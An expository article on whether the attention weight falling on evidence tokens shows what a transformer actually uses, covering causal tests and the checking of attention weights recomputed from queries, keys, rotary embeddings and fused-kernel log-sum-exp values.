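# Attention on evidence tokens as a measure of what a transformer uses, and how recomputed attention is checked

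## Attention weights, evidence mass and what it means to use a token

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, uses attention to move information between the positions of its input. At each position it computes weights over the positions it can read, and those weights sum to one. Researchers who want to know whether a model relied on a particular passage often add up the weights that fall on it. If the clause of a contract that holds the answer receives 60% of the attention, they take that as a measure of how much the clause mattered. H2O and SnapKV, two methods that save memory by dropping part of the input during generation, also use attention this way. They keep the tokens with the most accumulated attention, which, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), assumes that attention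 tracks causal importance.

### What an attention head computes

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe the running vector at each position as a residual stream, to which every layer adds an update. Leaving out normalisation steps, layer $\ell$ computes

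$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately, and only the attention step moves information between positions. After the last layer, a text-generating model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

The attention step consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. In GPT-3, to take the example that Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives, the vector at each position has 12,288 components and each layer has 96 heads, which work with vectors of 128 components. From the vector $h_i$ at position $i$ a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value vector $v_i = W_V h_i$. The query at position $i$ and the key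 at position $j$ together give the attention score for that pair:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the number of components in a key. The division keeps the scores on a steady scale: if the components are independent with variance one, the raw product of two 128-component vectors has a standard deviation of about 11, and dividing by $\sqrt{128}$ brings it back to one. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

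$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

In a model that generates text from left to right, $r$ and $j$ run over position $i$ and all earlier positions. In an encoder, which processes a finished text, they can run over the whole input. Another matrix, $W_O$, maps $z_i$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer sums the contributions of all its heads.

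The model computes keys and values from the residual stream, and from the second layer onward the residual stream at each position already contains information from other positions. A large attention weight on position $j$ in layer 20 therefore applies to whatever the vector at $j$ holds by then, which may be much more than the original token or quite different from it.

### Evidence mass

Let $E$ be the set of evidence tokens, the tokens of the input that hold the information needed for the right answer. For one head and one query position $i$, the evidence mass is

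$$m_i = \sum_{j \in E} \alpha_{ij}.$$

Published figures are nearly always averages of this quantity over some set of heads, layers and query positions.

A token's evidence mass depends on the scores of the other tokens as well as its own. Suppose that, for one head and one query position, a single evidence token has score 4 and 1,000 other tokens have score −5. The evidence token contributes $e^4 \approx 54.6$ to the softmax denominator and the others contribute $1{,}000 \times e^{-5} \approx 6.7$ in total, so the evidence mass is 54.6 / 61.3, or 0.89. If we add three more tokens with score 4, perhaps from sentences that answer the same question differently, the denominator rises to 225.1 and the evidence mass falls to 0.24, although the evidence token's score and value vector haven't changed.

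Because the scores differ by nine, one rival adds as much to the softmax denominator as $e^9$, or roughly 8,100, dissimilar tokens. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, uses this property of softmax to argue that long inputs make retrieval fail mainly when they contain text that resembles the evidence. The result also depends heavily on which tokens are labelled as $E$. If the three rivals were exact copies of the evidence, a researcher who had marked only one copy would still report 0.24, whereas the four copies together hold 0.97.

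Papers that measure evidence mass measure different numbers, even once it is settled which tokens count as evidence. Liu uses it for retrieval of a four-digit code from a long text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) applies it to safety classifiers that must spot a harmful passage inside harmless material. *LongCrafter* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare training data for long-document questions, and *Don't Blink* (2026) extends it to models that reason about images.

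| Study | Query position | Heads and layers | Evidence tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu | last token of the prompt | mean of the eight heads that attend most to the evidence in a short context | the sentence stating the code |
| Chen and colleagues | last token before the verdict | mean over all heads and layers | the harmful passage |
| Yuan and colleagues | mean over all generated tokens | mean over all heads and layers | the annotated evidence |
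| *Don't Blink* | each generated token separately | mean over heads in selected layers | image tokens inside hand-drawn boxes |

The query position matters most when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) examined models that count letters in a sequence. In the trials selected for close inspection, attention moved along the letters while the model was counting, and the final answer position then attended partly to the counts the model had written down. Across the experiments, reasoning made the influence of the letters more even, but the final position still attended to them unevenly. Measuring attention only at that position would have missed much of how the letters influenced the answer.

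Averaging over heads can hide a large change. If one of 100 heads gives the evidence a weight of 0.90 and the rest give it 0.01 each, the average is 0.019. If that head drops to 0.10, the average falls to 0.011, a difference that looks negligible on most plots. Real models are less extreme, but their attention is also concentrated in a few heads. In the six classifiers that Chen and colleagues analysed, the top 5% of heads accounted for between 28% and 52% of all attention on the harmful passage. Selecting heads, as Liu does, avoids this problem, but heads chosen because they attend to the evidence start with a high mass by construction, and the selection includes no check that they affect the answer.

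Longer passages collect more attention because they have more tokens, so some researchers correct for length. Chen and colleagues divide the attention per token on the harmful passage by the attention per token on the surrounding text. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) compares the attention on a word with that on the average preceding position. Such corrections can reverse a result. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) lengthened a block of repeated text and found that left-to-right models gave the block more attention in total but less per token, so it was defensible to say that they attended either more or less to the block. In the worked example, the ratio used by Chen and colleagues is about 8,100 before the rivals are added and still about 320 afterwards, if the rivals count as surrounding text. The head therefore still counts as strongly selective for the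 evidence by that measure, although it now gives the evidence less than a quarter of its weight.

A related choice is whether to report attention on the evidence as a mass or as a share. *Don't Blink* warns that one can change while the other doesn't. If attention to a whole image falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the relevant region receives half of it both times, the evidence mass falls from 0.2 to 0.1, but the region's share of the image's attention is still one half.

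An attention sink is a position, usually the first token, that receives much attention but passes on little information. If a head gives 0.60 to the sink and 0.30 to the evidence, its evidence mass is 0.30 when the sink stays in the denominator and 0.75 when the researcher removes the sink and rescales. Liu leaves it in. A second head that has no sink and gives the evidence 0.50 has a higher evidence mass than the first head if the sink is kept, but a lower one if it is removed.

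### What it means to use a token

In this area "use" is best taken as causal dependence. A model uses a set of tokens on a given input if its output would change when someone changed or withheld the information in those tokens. Barez and colleagues give a general expression for the size of such an effect,

$$s(S, x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ the input, $M$ some score of the output such as the probability of the right answer, and the last term the same score after the researcher has replaced the part $S$ of the computation with reference values $\tilde h$. They define it for internal components. The same difference serves when $S$ is a stretch of the input.

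The result of removing a fact depends on what replaces it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) replace a fact with a "redacted" placeholder and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, so that any change in the output comes from the missing fact and not from an altered format. They concede that the placeholder is itself a signal to the model and suggest trying several replacements, including deletion and a mask of the same length. Repetition can also hide the model's dependence on a fact. If a document states the answer twice, removing either sentence may change nothing, and only removing both will show that the model depended on them.

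A model can contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers test whether information is present with a probe, usually a simple linear classifier that they fit to the model's internal vectors. Karim and colleagues gave models prompts that assigned words to keys, inserted filler, and asked for the word that belonged to one of the keys. They then looked only at trials where the model had named a wrong candidate. On Qwen2.5-3B, with 256 tokens of filler, a probe on the last layer recovered the right word in 74% of these failures, against about 2% by chance.

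Karim and colleagues express the gap as a ratio between used and available information. Used information is the mutual information between the right word and the model's choice, and available information is the mutual information between the right word and the internal state. High used information doesn't establish causal dependence, since it would also be high if the model had found the word from a second copy elsewhere in the prompt. Only their placeholder test bears on causal dependence.

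The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, the final-layer vectors for the objects encoded the count clearly but no longer affected the prediction. Middle-layer vectors could flip the prediction, even though a probe recovered little from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated the features a probe used into those that also mattered to the model's output and those that mattered only to the probe. Removing the shared features flipped the output substantially more often than removing the same number of probe-only features.

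Liu found that evidence mass predicted how badly a model did on a retrieval trial far better than input length did, but described this finding as "predictive, not causal" because the study never altered the attention. A competing sentence might draw weight away from the evidence and also make the answer worse by some other path. Evidence mass and performance would then rise and fall together without one causing the other.

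High attention to a word doesn't show that the word steers the prediction, even if words that do steer it tend to receive more attention. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, the words identified as steering a prediction received between 1.7 and 4.1 times the average attention, depending on the benchmark. Yet suppressing the tokens with the most attention worked poorly as a remedy. Many words receive a lot of attention, and finding those that distorted the prediction required tests that left out one word at a time.

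Finally, an attention map can be plausible because it highlights the sentence a person would have pointed to, yet not be faithful to how the model reached its output. Barez and colleagues criticize current evaluation practice for rewarding persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

Three kinds of intervention recur in attempts to measure use directly.

Ablation removes or replaces a token, a head or an activation and measures the change in the output. The replacement is often an average over other inputs, because later layers may never receive a vector of zeros in normal operation.

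Attention blocking sets chosen attention weights to zero so that one position cannot attend to another. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) call this attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They set the chosen scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which increases the remaining weights so that they still sum to one.

Activation patching copies an internal vector from the model's run on one input into its run on another and measures how far the output shifts toward that of the first run. It tests whether a component is enough to carry the difference between the two inputs, while ablation tests whether the output needs that component.

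Altering the evidence in the prompt tests its total effect on the output, including any effect that passes through other token positions. Blocking the final position from attending to the evidence removes only the direct route, which is also the only route that evidence mass at the final position can measure.

### Whether the weight is real, and whether it measures use

Anyone who reports an evidence mass needs to establish whether the number is the model's own attention weight and whether that weight measures use. The first is uncertain because fast implementations use fused kernels, GPU code that computes a head's output without storing the weights. Researchers therefore have to recalculate the weights or run a slower version of the model, and either can go wrong. Even correct weights may not measure use. Chedid shows algebraically that moving an amount $\delta$ of weight from position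 2 to position 1 changes a head's output by $\delta(v_1 - v_2)$, which is zero when the two value vectors are equal.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) describes a case in which the attention weights were accurate but failed to show which heads mattered. The study used Laya, an encoder with 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions in a single pass. Each option has a name and a description, and the model scores the option at a marker token placed in front of it. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a version they had fine-tuned followed the name on 59% of 951 questions. The model should not rely on the names, but the test of whether it uses them is the same as for evidence tokens. To read the attention weights, the researchers replaced the model's attention code with a version that exposes them. On 48 items, the outputs before the final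 softmax differed from those of the standard code by at most 0.00006, the chosen answer was always the same, and the weights of every head summed to one. These checks leave little reason to doubt that the exposed weights were the ones the model computed with.

They then compared attention mass with the effects of their interventions and found a rank correlation of 0.01 across heads. Using attention to pick out the important heads would therefore have worked about as well as picking at random.

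Across layers, however, the correlation was 0.73. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 cut the rate of following the name from 67% to 16% on a sample of 320 questions, while accuracy on unaltered questions stayed at 90%. So attention did indicate roughly where in the network the names entered the decision. The failure at the level of heads is partly explained by how small the differences between heads were, which would make them hard for any measure to rank. The effect was spread over dozens of heads, and the largest single one accounted for 9 percentage points. The study covers one architecture and synthetic questions.

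*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model for a number-theoretic task, whose input has one position for each whole number. Attention weights correctly distinguished the prime-numbered positions from the rest but were misleading about which primes mattered most. Position 11 was among the most heavily attended but was not in the top ten by patching effect, while position 31, which had the largest patching effect, received less than 0.01 of the attention weight in the head used for the comparison.

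In at least one other case, a head's attention did identify tokens it used. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) distinguishes where a head attends from whether its effect depends on the tokens it attends to, and tests the second by blocking attention to those tokens. For one head in a model that assigns codes to notes, blocking attention to earlier mentions of a competing code removed the head's whole effect on the decision in the median case. Blocking attention to matched mentions of other codes removed none of the effect, and the difference was in the same direction on all 92 notes.

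## Recomputing attention from queries and keys

An evidence mass is a sum of attention weights, but most software for running large language models never stores those weights. For an input of $N$ tokens, each head has an $N \times N$ table of weights, and eager attention stores the whole table. At 2,048 tokens, one head's table takes 8 MiB in a 16-bit number format. At 32,768 tokens it takes 2 GiB, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads would need 2 TiB to store the tables for every head.

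### What a fused kernel keeps

Fused kernels avoid that cost. Boychev, Petrov and Dimitrov (2026), in *Fast and Exact Relative-Position Attention via Structure-Aware Kernels*, explain how FlashAttention does it. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. The kernel loads a block of queries onto the chip and works through the keys and values block by block, computing scores there and discarding them as it goes. For each query it carries a running maximum $c$ of the scores, a running denominator $Z$ and an unnormalised output $u$. When a new block $T$ of keys arrives, it updates them:

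$$c' = \max\big(c, \max_{j \in T} s_{ij}\big), \qquad Z' = e^{c-c'}Z + \sum_{j \in T} e^{s_{ij}-c'}, \qquad u' = e^{c-c'}u + \sum_{j \in T} e^{s_{ij}-c'}v_j.$$

Subtracting the maximum keeps the exponentials from overflowing, and the factor $e^{c-c'}$ rescales what the kernel has already added up. After the last block the head's output is $u/Z$. The kernel also saves one number per query, the log-sum-exp of its scores:

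$$L_i = c + \log Z = \log \sum_r e^{s_{ir}}.$$

Training needs the weights a second time, to compute gradients, and the kernel then rebuilds them from $L$. Since $e^{L_i}$ is the softmax denominator, any single weight is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \exp(s_{ij} - L_i),$$

with no approximation. In the earlier example of one evidence token with score 4 among 1,000 tokens with score −5, the denominator was 61.3, so $L$ is 4.116 and the evidence token's weight is $\exp(4 - 4.116) = 0.89$. Someone who has $L$ therefore needs only the scores of the evidence tokens to get the evidence mass. For a 20-token sentence in a 32,768-token document, that means 20 products per head.

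$L$ can also be computed in parts, because the denominators of separate groups of keys add. *Stream-CQSA* (Bian and Akey, 2026) uses this to complete attention calls that overflow a GPU's memory. It splits the input into overlapping subsequences, masks the pairs that would otherwise be counted twice, and sums the resulting numerators and denominators.

Some libraries do not return $L$. Without it, a researcher has to score every key that the query can read, but for one query position this takes little memory. At 32,768 tokens, a single row of weights in 32-bit numbers takes 128 KiB per head. Code for finding retrieval heads, the heads that copy information out of a long context, uses a related method. According to its documentation, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, FlashAttention cannot return the attention matrix, so the program first caches the context with FlashAttention.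 Once the keys are cached, ordinary attention for one more query needs only one row per head. Averaging over all query positions, as some of the studies described above do, still takes time that grows with the square of the length, but a program can compute the average row by row without storing the full matrix.

### The calculation for a standard decoder

A decoder is a model that generates text from left to right, and most current ones use rotary position embedding. Huang, Chlon and Chlon (2026), in *RoPE attention is an exact forward-pass gradient step with softmax intact*, write out the attention of such a model in full. In the notation used here it is

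$$q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j + b_K,$$

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\big(R(p_i)\,q_i\big)^\top \big(R(p_j)\,k_j\big)}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r \in I_i} e^{s_{ir}}}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector that enters the attention step, after the layer's normalisation. The constant vectors $b_Q$ and $b_K$ are biases, which only some models add. $R(p)$ is the rotation for position $p$, and $I_i$ is the set of positions that position $i$ can attend to.

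The usual way to get $q$ and $k$ is with a hook, a function that copies the output of a chosen part of the model each time that part finishes running. If the hook is on the query and key projections, the copied output already includes the biases. Computing $q$ and $k$ from saved hidden vectors and the weight matrices instead requires applying the normalisation and adding the biases by hand. A missing query bias always matters, because it would have added a different amount to each key's score. A missing key bias matters only in a model with rotation, which turns $b_K$ by a different angle at each position. Without rotation, the key bias would have added the same amount, $q_i^\top b_K$, to every score in the row, which doesn't change the softmax output.

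The query and key projections each return one long vector per token, which the program has to split into heads. Many models save memory by using grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head. If a layer has 32 query heads, eight key heads and 128 components per head, its query projection returns 4,096 numbers per token and its key projection returns 1,024. Code that reshapes both into 32 heads of 128 can run without an error, but it treats the keys of four neighbouring tokens as a single token with 32 heads, so 576 tokens become 144.

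The right procedure is to split the key output into eight heads and repeat each one four times in a row, so that query heads 0 to 3 use key head 0, query heads 4 to 7 use key head 1, and so on. Repeating the whole set of eight four times instead gives an array of the same shape but pairs most query heads with the wrong keys.

The next step is to rotate the queries and keys. This step is easy to miss because the model applies it after the projections, so hooks on the projections don't capture it. In *Discrepancy Between Layer-Wise Density Plots vs. Mean Trajectory Plots*, a question on Hugging Face's forum, a user had hooked the projections of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, to see whether text queries pointed less towards image keys when the model hallucinated. The first reply explained that the hooks had captured the vectors before rotation. The similarities were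 a valid statistic about those vectors, but the model computes its attention scores from the rotated ones.

Rotary embedding groups the components of a query or key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle equal to the token's position times that pair's frequency. The rotation doesn't change the vector's length. Because it applies to both query and key, their dot product depends on the difference between their positions.

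A case with a single pair shows how much this can matter. Let the query and two keys all be (2, 0) before rotation, with one key at the query's own position and the other three positions away. The rotation is one radian per position, and the scale is $1/\sqrt{2}$. Without rotation both scores are $4/\sqrt{2} = 2.83$ and each key gets a weight of 0.5. With rotation the near key keeps its score, but the far key now points almost the opposite way and scores $4\cos(3)/\sqrt{2} = -2.80$. Its weight is

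$$\frac{e^{-2.80}}{e^{2.83} + e^{-2.80}} = 0.004.$$

If the far key were the evidence, the unrotated calculation would report an evidence mass of 0.5 for a head that gives it almost no weight. If that key were six positions away, however, it would be rotated almost a full circle and its true weight would be 0.47, so the same mistake would be hard to notice.

Real heads mix many frequencies. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026) studied in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, a shift of 16 positions turns the fastest pair by 16 radians, about two and a half full circles, and the pairs in the slowest group by at most 0.0015 radians. A head whose scores come mostly from slow pairs will have nearly the same weights with and without rotation over short distances. Unrotated weights can therefore look plausible, and a test on a few heads and a short sentence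 may not detect the missing rotation.

The recomputation has to use the same position indices the model used. Adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't matter if padding at the front makes the text start at position 7 instead of 0, but gaps in the indices do matter. In one experiment, Liu deleted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between a question and its answer options and advanced the later position indices by the same amount. Recomputing the weights from each token's place in the shortened input would put the question and options up to 30,000 positions too close together.

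Implementations also differ in whether they pair neighbouring components or pair the first component with the one halfway along the vector. Calling the model's own rotation function, with the indices from the run under study, also ensures the correct pairing.

After scaling the scores by $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, the program removes the keys that the model's mask excludes, such as later positions and padding. It keeps the query's own position. According to Huang and colleagues' gradient-step paper, if a token's weight on itself is $\pi$, every other weight is $1 - \pi$ times what it would be if its own position were left out. Leaving that position out when $\pi$ is 0.2 would therefore raise a true evidence mass of 0.40 to 0.50.

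The product and the softmax belong in 32-bit arithmetic even if the model runs in 16 bits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 20 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can move a score of that size by up to 0.0625. How far this moves the evidence mass follows from the way softmax responds to a change in its scores. If every evidence token's score is off by $d$ and all the other scores are right, an evidence mass of $m$ becomes

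$$m' = \frac{m\,e^{d}}{1 - m + m\,e^{d}}.$$

With $m = 0.5$ and $d = 0.0625$ this gives 0.516. Converting the finished scores to 32 bits doesn't undo their rounding. The recalculation should still start from the rounded queries and keys, because the model itself used the rounded values.

The last step is to add up the weights on the evidence tokens, and the recorded positions of those tokens can be wrong too. The script in the forum question assumed that the image occupied 576 consecutive positions starting at the first image marker. The reply recommended using the marker's token number to find the image positions instead, since some versions of the software produce a different count. If a program replaces one marker with 576 image positions after the researcher has noted where the evidence sentence starts, every position after the marker is off by 575, and the researcher will assign correct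 weights to the wrong words.

The formula above is incomplete for models that normalise their queries and keys, limit how far back a head can read, or add a term to the score.

### Comparing recomputed weights with eager weights

The direct test is to run the model with eager attention on inputs short enough to fit in memory and compare its attention weights with the recomputed ones. The queries, keys and eager weights should all come from the same run. If the queries come from a fused run and the weights from an eager one, the differences between the two sets of weights will include small rounding differences accumulated over earlier layers as well as any mistakes in the formula.

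The largest absolute difference between a recomputed weight and the model's own is the easiest error to compute, but it can understate the error in the total weight on a long passage. If the weights on 200 evidence tokens are each too low by 0.001, the evidence mass is too low by 0.2.

A divergence for each row of weights takes the whole distribution into account. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

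$$D_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} \log \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\hat\alpha_{ij}},$$

where $\hat\alpha_{ij}$ is the recomputed weight. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, no set of tokens can then have a mass that is wrong by more than $\sqrt{D_i/2}$. A divergence of 0.0002 guarantees that the evidence mass is within 0.01, whichever tokens count as evidence. The guarantee holds row by row. An average over 2,000 rows can be tiny although the one row that the study uses is badly wrong.

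The most important number is the error in the evidence mass itself, $|\hat m_i - m_i|$, which a researcher should compute for the same heads, layers and query positions that the study uses.

A high correlation between the true and recomputed attention weights doesn't show that the recomputation is correct. Suppose a head attends to 1,000 tokens and gives 0.60 to an attention sink, 0.02 to each of ten evidence tokens, and the remaining 0.20 to the other 989 in equal parts. A faulty recomputation gets the sink right but gives each evidence token only 0.005 and spreads the difference equally over the other 989. The total weight on evidence falls from 0.20 to 0.05, but the correlation is still 0.997 because the sink dominates it. Rank correlation can also miss errors. Forgetting to divide the scores by $\sqrt{128}$ doesn't change the order of the weights in a row, but in a row of two tokens with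 correct scores of 1 and 0, it raises the first token's weight from 0.73 to 0.99999.

Checking that the recomputed weights sum to one is an even weaker test, because softmax turns any set of scores into weights that sum to one. If the kernel returns $L$, computing the weights as $\exp(s_{ij} - L_i)$ makes the sum informative. In the two-key example, the true $L$ is 2.832 and the unrotated scores give weights that sum to 1.99, which reveals the mistake without an eager run. Errors that cancel in the sum would still go undetected.

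Several mistakes are invisible to tests that look reasonable:

| Mistake | A test that misses it | A test that finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| rotation left out | sum of the softmax weights | eager weights, at several distances |
| scale left out | rank correlation within a row | error in evidence mass |
| causal mask left out | any comparison at the last position, which may read everything | the same comparison at earlier positions |
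| query's own position left out | correlation over the other positions, which is exactly 1 | error in evidence mass |
| key heads repeated in the wrong order | a check of head 0 alone, which gets the right keys anyway | a check of every head |

The acceptable error depends on the size of the effect under study. To detect a fall in evidence mass from 0.30 to 0.25, an error of 0.002 is acceptable but one of 0.05 is too large. The size of the error also helps show whether rounding could have caused it. If a 32-bit comparison on the same queries and keys shows differences in the second decimal place, the likely cause is a mistake in the formula, and the error will probably be larger on other inputs.

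### Comparing weights times values with the layer's output

Recomputed weights that match the eager weights on short inputs may not match them on long inputs, where a model may use different rotation frequencies or another mask. Eager weights are also hardest to get on long inputs, where the fused kernel is most useful, so researchers need a check that works at any length. One option is to capture the value vectors and the input to the output matrix $W_O$, which is the heads' outputs concatenated. Multiplying the recomputed weights by the values should reproduce this input. Checking a single query position requires computing one row of weights per head, and the real outputs come from the fused run.

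A large mismatch shows that something is wrong with the weights, the values or the way the program lined them up. Agreement is harder to interpret. The error in a head's output is

$$\hat z_i - z_i = \sum_j (\hat\alpha_{ij} - \alpha_{ij})\,v_j,$$

and, as Chedid's algebra showed, it is zero if weight has only moved between tokens with the same value vector. Take a document that contains the answer twice, and suppose that the two copies have nearly the same values in some layer. The head gives 0.6 to the marked copy and 0.1 to the other. A recomputation with the wrong positions swaps the two numbers. The output hardly changes, but the evidence mass is now 0.1. Huang and colleagues make the general point in their paper on finite responses, where they look for changes to a query that leave attention untouched: preserving a head's output is a weaker condition than preserving its attention distribution.

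On long inputs, the output can't determine the weights even if all the values differ. A head with 128 components gives 128 equations for the weights, and requiring the weights to sum to one adds another. With 1,000 tokens, that leaves at least 871 independent directions in which the weights could change without changing the output. An ordinary programming mistake is unlikely to change the weights only in those directions, so the check is still worth making. But it is weakest for evidence that has close competitors, which is also where people most want to know how the attention divides.

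A researcher can get around this because the kernel applies the weights to whatever values it receives. If the researcher intercepts the model's call to the fused kernel and repeats it with the same queries, keys and mask, but with a value of 1 for evidence tokens and 0 for all others, the kernel returns the evidence mass for every query position. Each dimension of the value vector can mark a different passage, so one extra call can measure up to 128 passages in a head with 128 dimensions. The researcher doesn't have to reproduce the rotation, scale or mask, because the repeated call reuses what the model passed to the kernel. The results include the kernel's 16-bit rounding, and the method gives sums over chosen groups of tokens instead of the full set of weights.

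### Published checks

The gradient-step paper by Huang and colleagues rewrites a head's output as one step of gradient descent. In September 2026 they compared the rewritten form with the original on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with biases on its projections. They took the first 511 tokens of each of 16 articles and examined all 14 query heads in layer 23 (counting from zero), with 32 alternative tokens at the next position.

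In 64-bit arithmetic the two forms agreed with a mean squared error of about $10^{-29}$. This confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether the reconstruction matches the model, since both forms use the same reconstructed quantities. A more informative test compared the recomputed output, after applying $W_O$ and summing over heads, with the output the model produced in 32 bits. The mean squared error was $7.01 \times 10^{-14}$, and the largest single difference was 0.000014. The typical error was about 0.0000003, while the same output computed over the 511 tokens alone had a typical size of 0.67. A missing bias or rotation would almost certainly have caused a much larger discrepancy. However, this test covered only outputs, in one layer and on short inputs, and the paper doesn't compare attention weights.

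The finite-response paper, by an overlapping team, gives a formula for how a head's output changes when someone edits keys and values. Huang and colleagues ran 5,120 such edits on two sizes of Qwen2.5, using code that handles both biases and grouped-query attention. They multiplied each predicted change in the attention output by a gradient and compared the result with the one from the model's 32-bit run, finding a largest discrepancy of 0.0000026. Two ways of evaluating the formula in 64 bits differed by at most $1.31 \times 10^{-14}$. These tests extend the evidence to more layers and to how the softmax responds when scores change, but they too concern outputs.

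Those runs used 32-bit arithmetic, but most large models run in 16 bits on fused kernels. To measure the kernels' accuracy, Bian and Akey drew random queries, keys and values for 8,192 tokens and eight heads of 64 components, computed the attention output in 64 bits as a reference, and averaged the kernels' relative error over ten draws.

| Method | float16 | bfloat16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FlashAttention-2 | 0.00027 | 0.0022 |
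| PyTorch's default attention function | 0.00027 | 0.0022 |
| Stream-CQSA, one level of splitting | 0.00017 | 0.0014 |

Bian and Akey say their method has lower error because it returns a 32-bit result, while the others round theirs to 16 bits at the end. A sizeable part of the kernels' error therefore comes from the final rounding rather than the attention calculation.

These figures suggest that a correct 32-bit recomputation should differ from a bfloat16 output by roughly 0.2%, so a check that demands agreement to five decimal places would reject it. The inputs were random, though, so the scores varied little and attention spread over thousands of tokens. Trained heads often concentrate on a few positions, and their errors may differ. The reference also used the same queries and keys as the kernels, so the test could not reveal mistakes in capturing those vectors.

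The study of the Laya encoder described earlier did not recompute attention, because the model's answers depended on the same weights that the researchers recorded. A match with the standard code is therefore more convincing than a match between the layer's output and a separate calculation.

All runs in Liu used 16-bit model weights and PyTorch's SDPA, a function that selects a suitable kernel for the hardware and returns only the output, not the attention weights. The paper doesn't state how the program read the attention weights at the last token of the prompt, and it doesn't report checking them against eager weights or the layer's output.

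The longest inputs had 32,768 tokens, and the machines were a workstation with 64 GB of memory and a laptop GPU with 16 GB. At that length, the full attention tables for 32 heads would take up 64 GiB, and the models have many more heads, so the program probably computed only the final row or discarded each layer's table before computing the next. Either method would give the right weights if implemented correctly. The weights predicted retrieval failures, which is some reason to trust them, but weights computed without rotation could have predicted the failures too, since they would still reflect how closely a rival sentence resembles the evidence.

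### Explaining a score is a different task

Several recent methods also decompose queries and keys and are easily confused with recomputation. They try to explain a score by approximating it as a sum of components that people can interpret. If the sum is close to the real score, that supports the explanation, but it doesn't justify using the approximation in place of the real weight.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that, without rotation, a score is a product of two residual-stream vectors with a fixed matrix between them. They train sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions called features. Each residual-stream vector $h$ becomes

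$$h = \sum_a x_a f_a + b + e,$$

where $f_a$ are the features, $x_a$ their strengths, $b$ a constant and $e$ whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Multiplying out the score then gives one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature, along with the terms that involve $b$ or $e$. All the terms together equal the score exactly. The ones that people can interpret usually don't.

Kamath and colleagues take their examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model completes the name. In the heads that carry the information, much of the attention score for "Sally" came from features for the name of an aunt or uncle and features for names in general. The researchers then removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key of "Sally" in roughly 3–10% of heads, leaving it in place everywhere else. The model stopped repeating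 the name and offered generic names for aunts. This result supports their explanation of why the heads attended to "Sally", which correct attention weights alone could not provide.

They point out two limits. Rotary embedding makes the matrix between the two vectors depend on their positions, so position affects the score without appearing among the features. And explaining one score doesn't explain the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of the other tokens.

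Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, use a method that needs no autoencoder but requires choosing the feature in advance. They average the product $q k^\top$ over pairs in which query and key match on the feature, then subtract the average over pairs that don't match. The result is a matrix whose main directions show where the head encodes the feature. In small attention heads that they trained on artificial data, the method recovered the right number of dimensions for each feature as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the features. When it didn't, the features overlapped and the method got the number wrong.

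In Llama 3.1-8B they studied prompts that place nine objects in labelled boxes and then ask for the box of one object. Some heads found the box partly by the object's place in the list and partly by its identity. Lee and colleagues split the query into a part for each and a remainder, which splits every score in the same way:

$$s_{ij} = s_{ij}^{\text{order}} + s_{ij}^{\text{identity}} + s_{ij}^{\text{rest}}.$$

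The equation holds exactly because its last term contains whatever the features don't explain, which is a visible share in the example they plot. The split between the first two terms also depends on which part they remove first, if the two parts overlap. They ran a related test on heads that picked out items of a requested category, swapping the category information between the keys of two items. Attention shifted towards the new item, but not completely, which suggests that the heads also relied on features the method had missed.

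A small unexplained part of the score can greatly change the recomputed evidence mass. If the known features fully explain the other tokens' scores but leave one unit of each evidence token's score unexplained, the formula given earlier gives an evidence mass of 0.27 when the true value is 0.50.

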